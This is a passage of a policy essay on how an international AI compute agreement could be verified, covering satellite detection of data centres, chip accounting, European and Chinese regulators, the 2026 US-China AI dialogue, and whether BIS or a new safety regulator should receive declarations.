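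Even if inspectors have the right to carry out challenge inspections, they can't ask to visit a site they don't know exists. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because these need large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could reach even the 10^27 limit in about ten months.

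Sales records can help limit how many chips anyone could hide. Researchers have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could be found for much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A national body would be especially valuable here because it could order sellers to identify their customers before an agreement took effect.

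### The European AI Office

In Europe, an American regulator would deal mainly with the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

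National authorities, rather than the AI Office, license chip exports under a common European regulation. The Dutch government, for example, decides on exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and a federal export office handles applications in Germany. Europe therefore already divides authority over compute much as the United States would if Congress created a safety regulator and left exports with BIS.

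The AI Office would still need new powers to be a full counterpart, because the rules for general-purpose models cover what developers build and don't provide for counting chips in data centres. Europe could follow the model of nuclear safeguards, under which the Commission keeps accounts of civilian nuclear material across the European Union and sends its own inspectors to work alongside those of the IAEA.

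### China's agencies and the dialogue with Washington

China divides oversight of AI and computing among several bodies, and outsiders know little about how they coordinate. The Cyberspace Administration registers AI services before companies offer them to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the computing industry, while the National Development and Reform Commission plans large infrastructure, including data centres. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls. In 2025 a group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in exchanges with foreign safety institutes, but it isn't a regulator.

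Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law with a compute threshold, but China does not appear to have a general requirement to report large training runs. China's national office for the chemical weapons treaty is in its industry ministry, so China might also put a ministry that promotes the AI industry in charge of AI declarations.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They formally established it during Xi's visit to Washington in September. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for reporting incidents, according to their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name for it is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese name is the AI Dialogue.

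The White House announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents didn't name the agencies that would run it or the incidents that would trigger its use, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought technical staff could work in existing safety institutes or new regulators.

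The United States has no federal requirement that AI developers report critical safety incidents. California requires large developers to report them to the state's emergency office, generally within 15 days, so state officials might learn of an incident before anyone responsible for communicating with the Chinese government. The State Department already has an office that exchanges arms-control notifications with other governments around the clock. It could send a warning about an AI incident within minutes, but only if someone reported the incident to it.

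In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. At the wider summit that day, Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December, although the September agreement called for one by November.

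The two governments have announced nothing that would limit training or chips, or allow inspections. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship currently allows.

### Whether only a safety regulator could be the counterpart

Supporters of a new regulator can argue that a foreign government won't cooperate with BIS, the agency that denies it chips. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries had both opposed the rule. Supporters can also argue that export-control law doesn't cover a training run in Texas, so BIS could not make the developer declare the run.

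The gap in export law is a reason to pass a new statute, whichever agency administers it. Congress passed a separate law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. As a result, American chemical plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must file declarations with BIS under the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations, even if they export nothing. The State Department is the official national authority, but BIS leads the team that receives international inspectors. If an owner refuses to let the inspectors in, the government can ask a judge for a warrant.

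Several agencies share the equivalent nuclear work, which shows that agencies other than a safety regulator can do this kind of work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects accounts of nuclear material from the companies it licenses, under Part 75 of its regulations. The Department of Energy handles its own sites. BIS collects reports from other civilian companies, such as makers of certain parts for uranium enrichment, under a protocol that took effect in 2009.

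The nuclear and chemical weapons precedents are weaker evidence that a rival would accept BIS in an AI agreement. The United States is a recognised nuclear power and opens its civilian sites to the IAEA voluntarily, so other countries' security doesn't depend much on what inspectors find there. The 1998 chemical weapons law also lets the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons and forbids sending samples to foreign laboratories. Congress might want similar exceptions for data centres, which could hold some of the country's most valuable secrets, and China would then ask for the same ones.

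China's conduct in 2026 suggests that it can tolerate an unwelcome counterpart. Bessent, who has spoken for the American side on the dialogue, runs one of the departments that directed the November chip rule. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September. But talking to an official is much easier than giving his government a list of data centres. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, TAG24 reports.

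The more serious problem with BIS is that it investigates chip smuggling. Under a two-country agreement, China would have to tell the United States how many chips of each model it had and where they were. Some would probably be smuggled Nvidia chips, and if BIS received the list, it could use the information to find the suppliers. China would therefore have good reason to leave those chips out, which would defeat the purpose of the declaration.

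An international agency could reduce this problem by keeping the declarations confidential, as the IAEA does with much of what states tell it. Without such an agency, the safety regulator or the State Department should receive China's list, and Congress should forbid its use in export cases. To get a more accurate count of Chinese computing power, the United States would have to accept that some smugglers would escape punishment.

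Which agency should handle American declarations depends on what the agreement limits. BIS could account for chips, since it knows the hardware and would run the domestic registry. Verifying a limit on training runs would require the safety regulator's records and its ability to examine how developers trained their models. If the agreement also set standards for safety tests, the regulator would have to lead, because BIS has no staff who could defend an American test to foreign experts.

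The State Department could then send a single declaration abroad for both agencies, as it does for chemicals. The statute should still make one agency responsible for discrepancies. Otherwise, when inspectors asked about the 1,200 missing chips, BIS might say that it had recorded their delivery correctly, and the regulator might say that it only tracked training runs.
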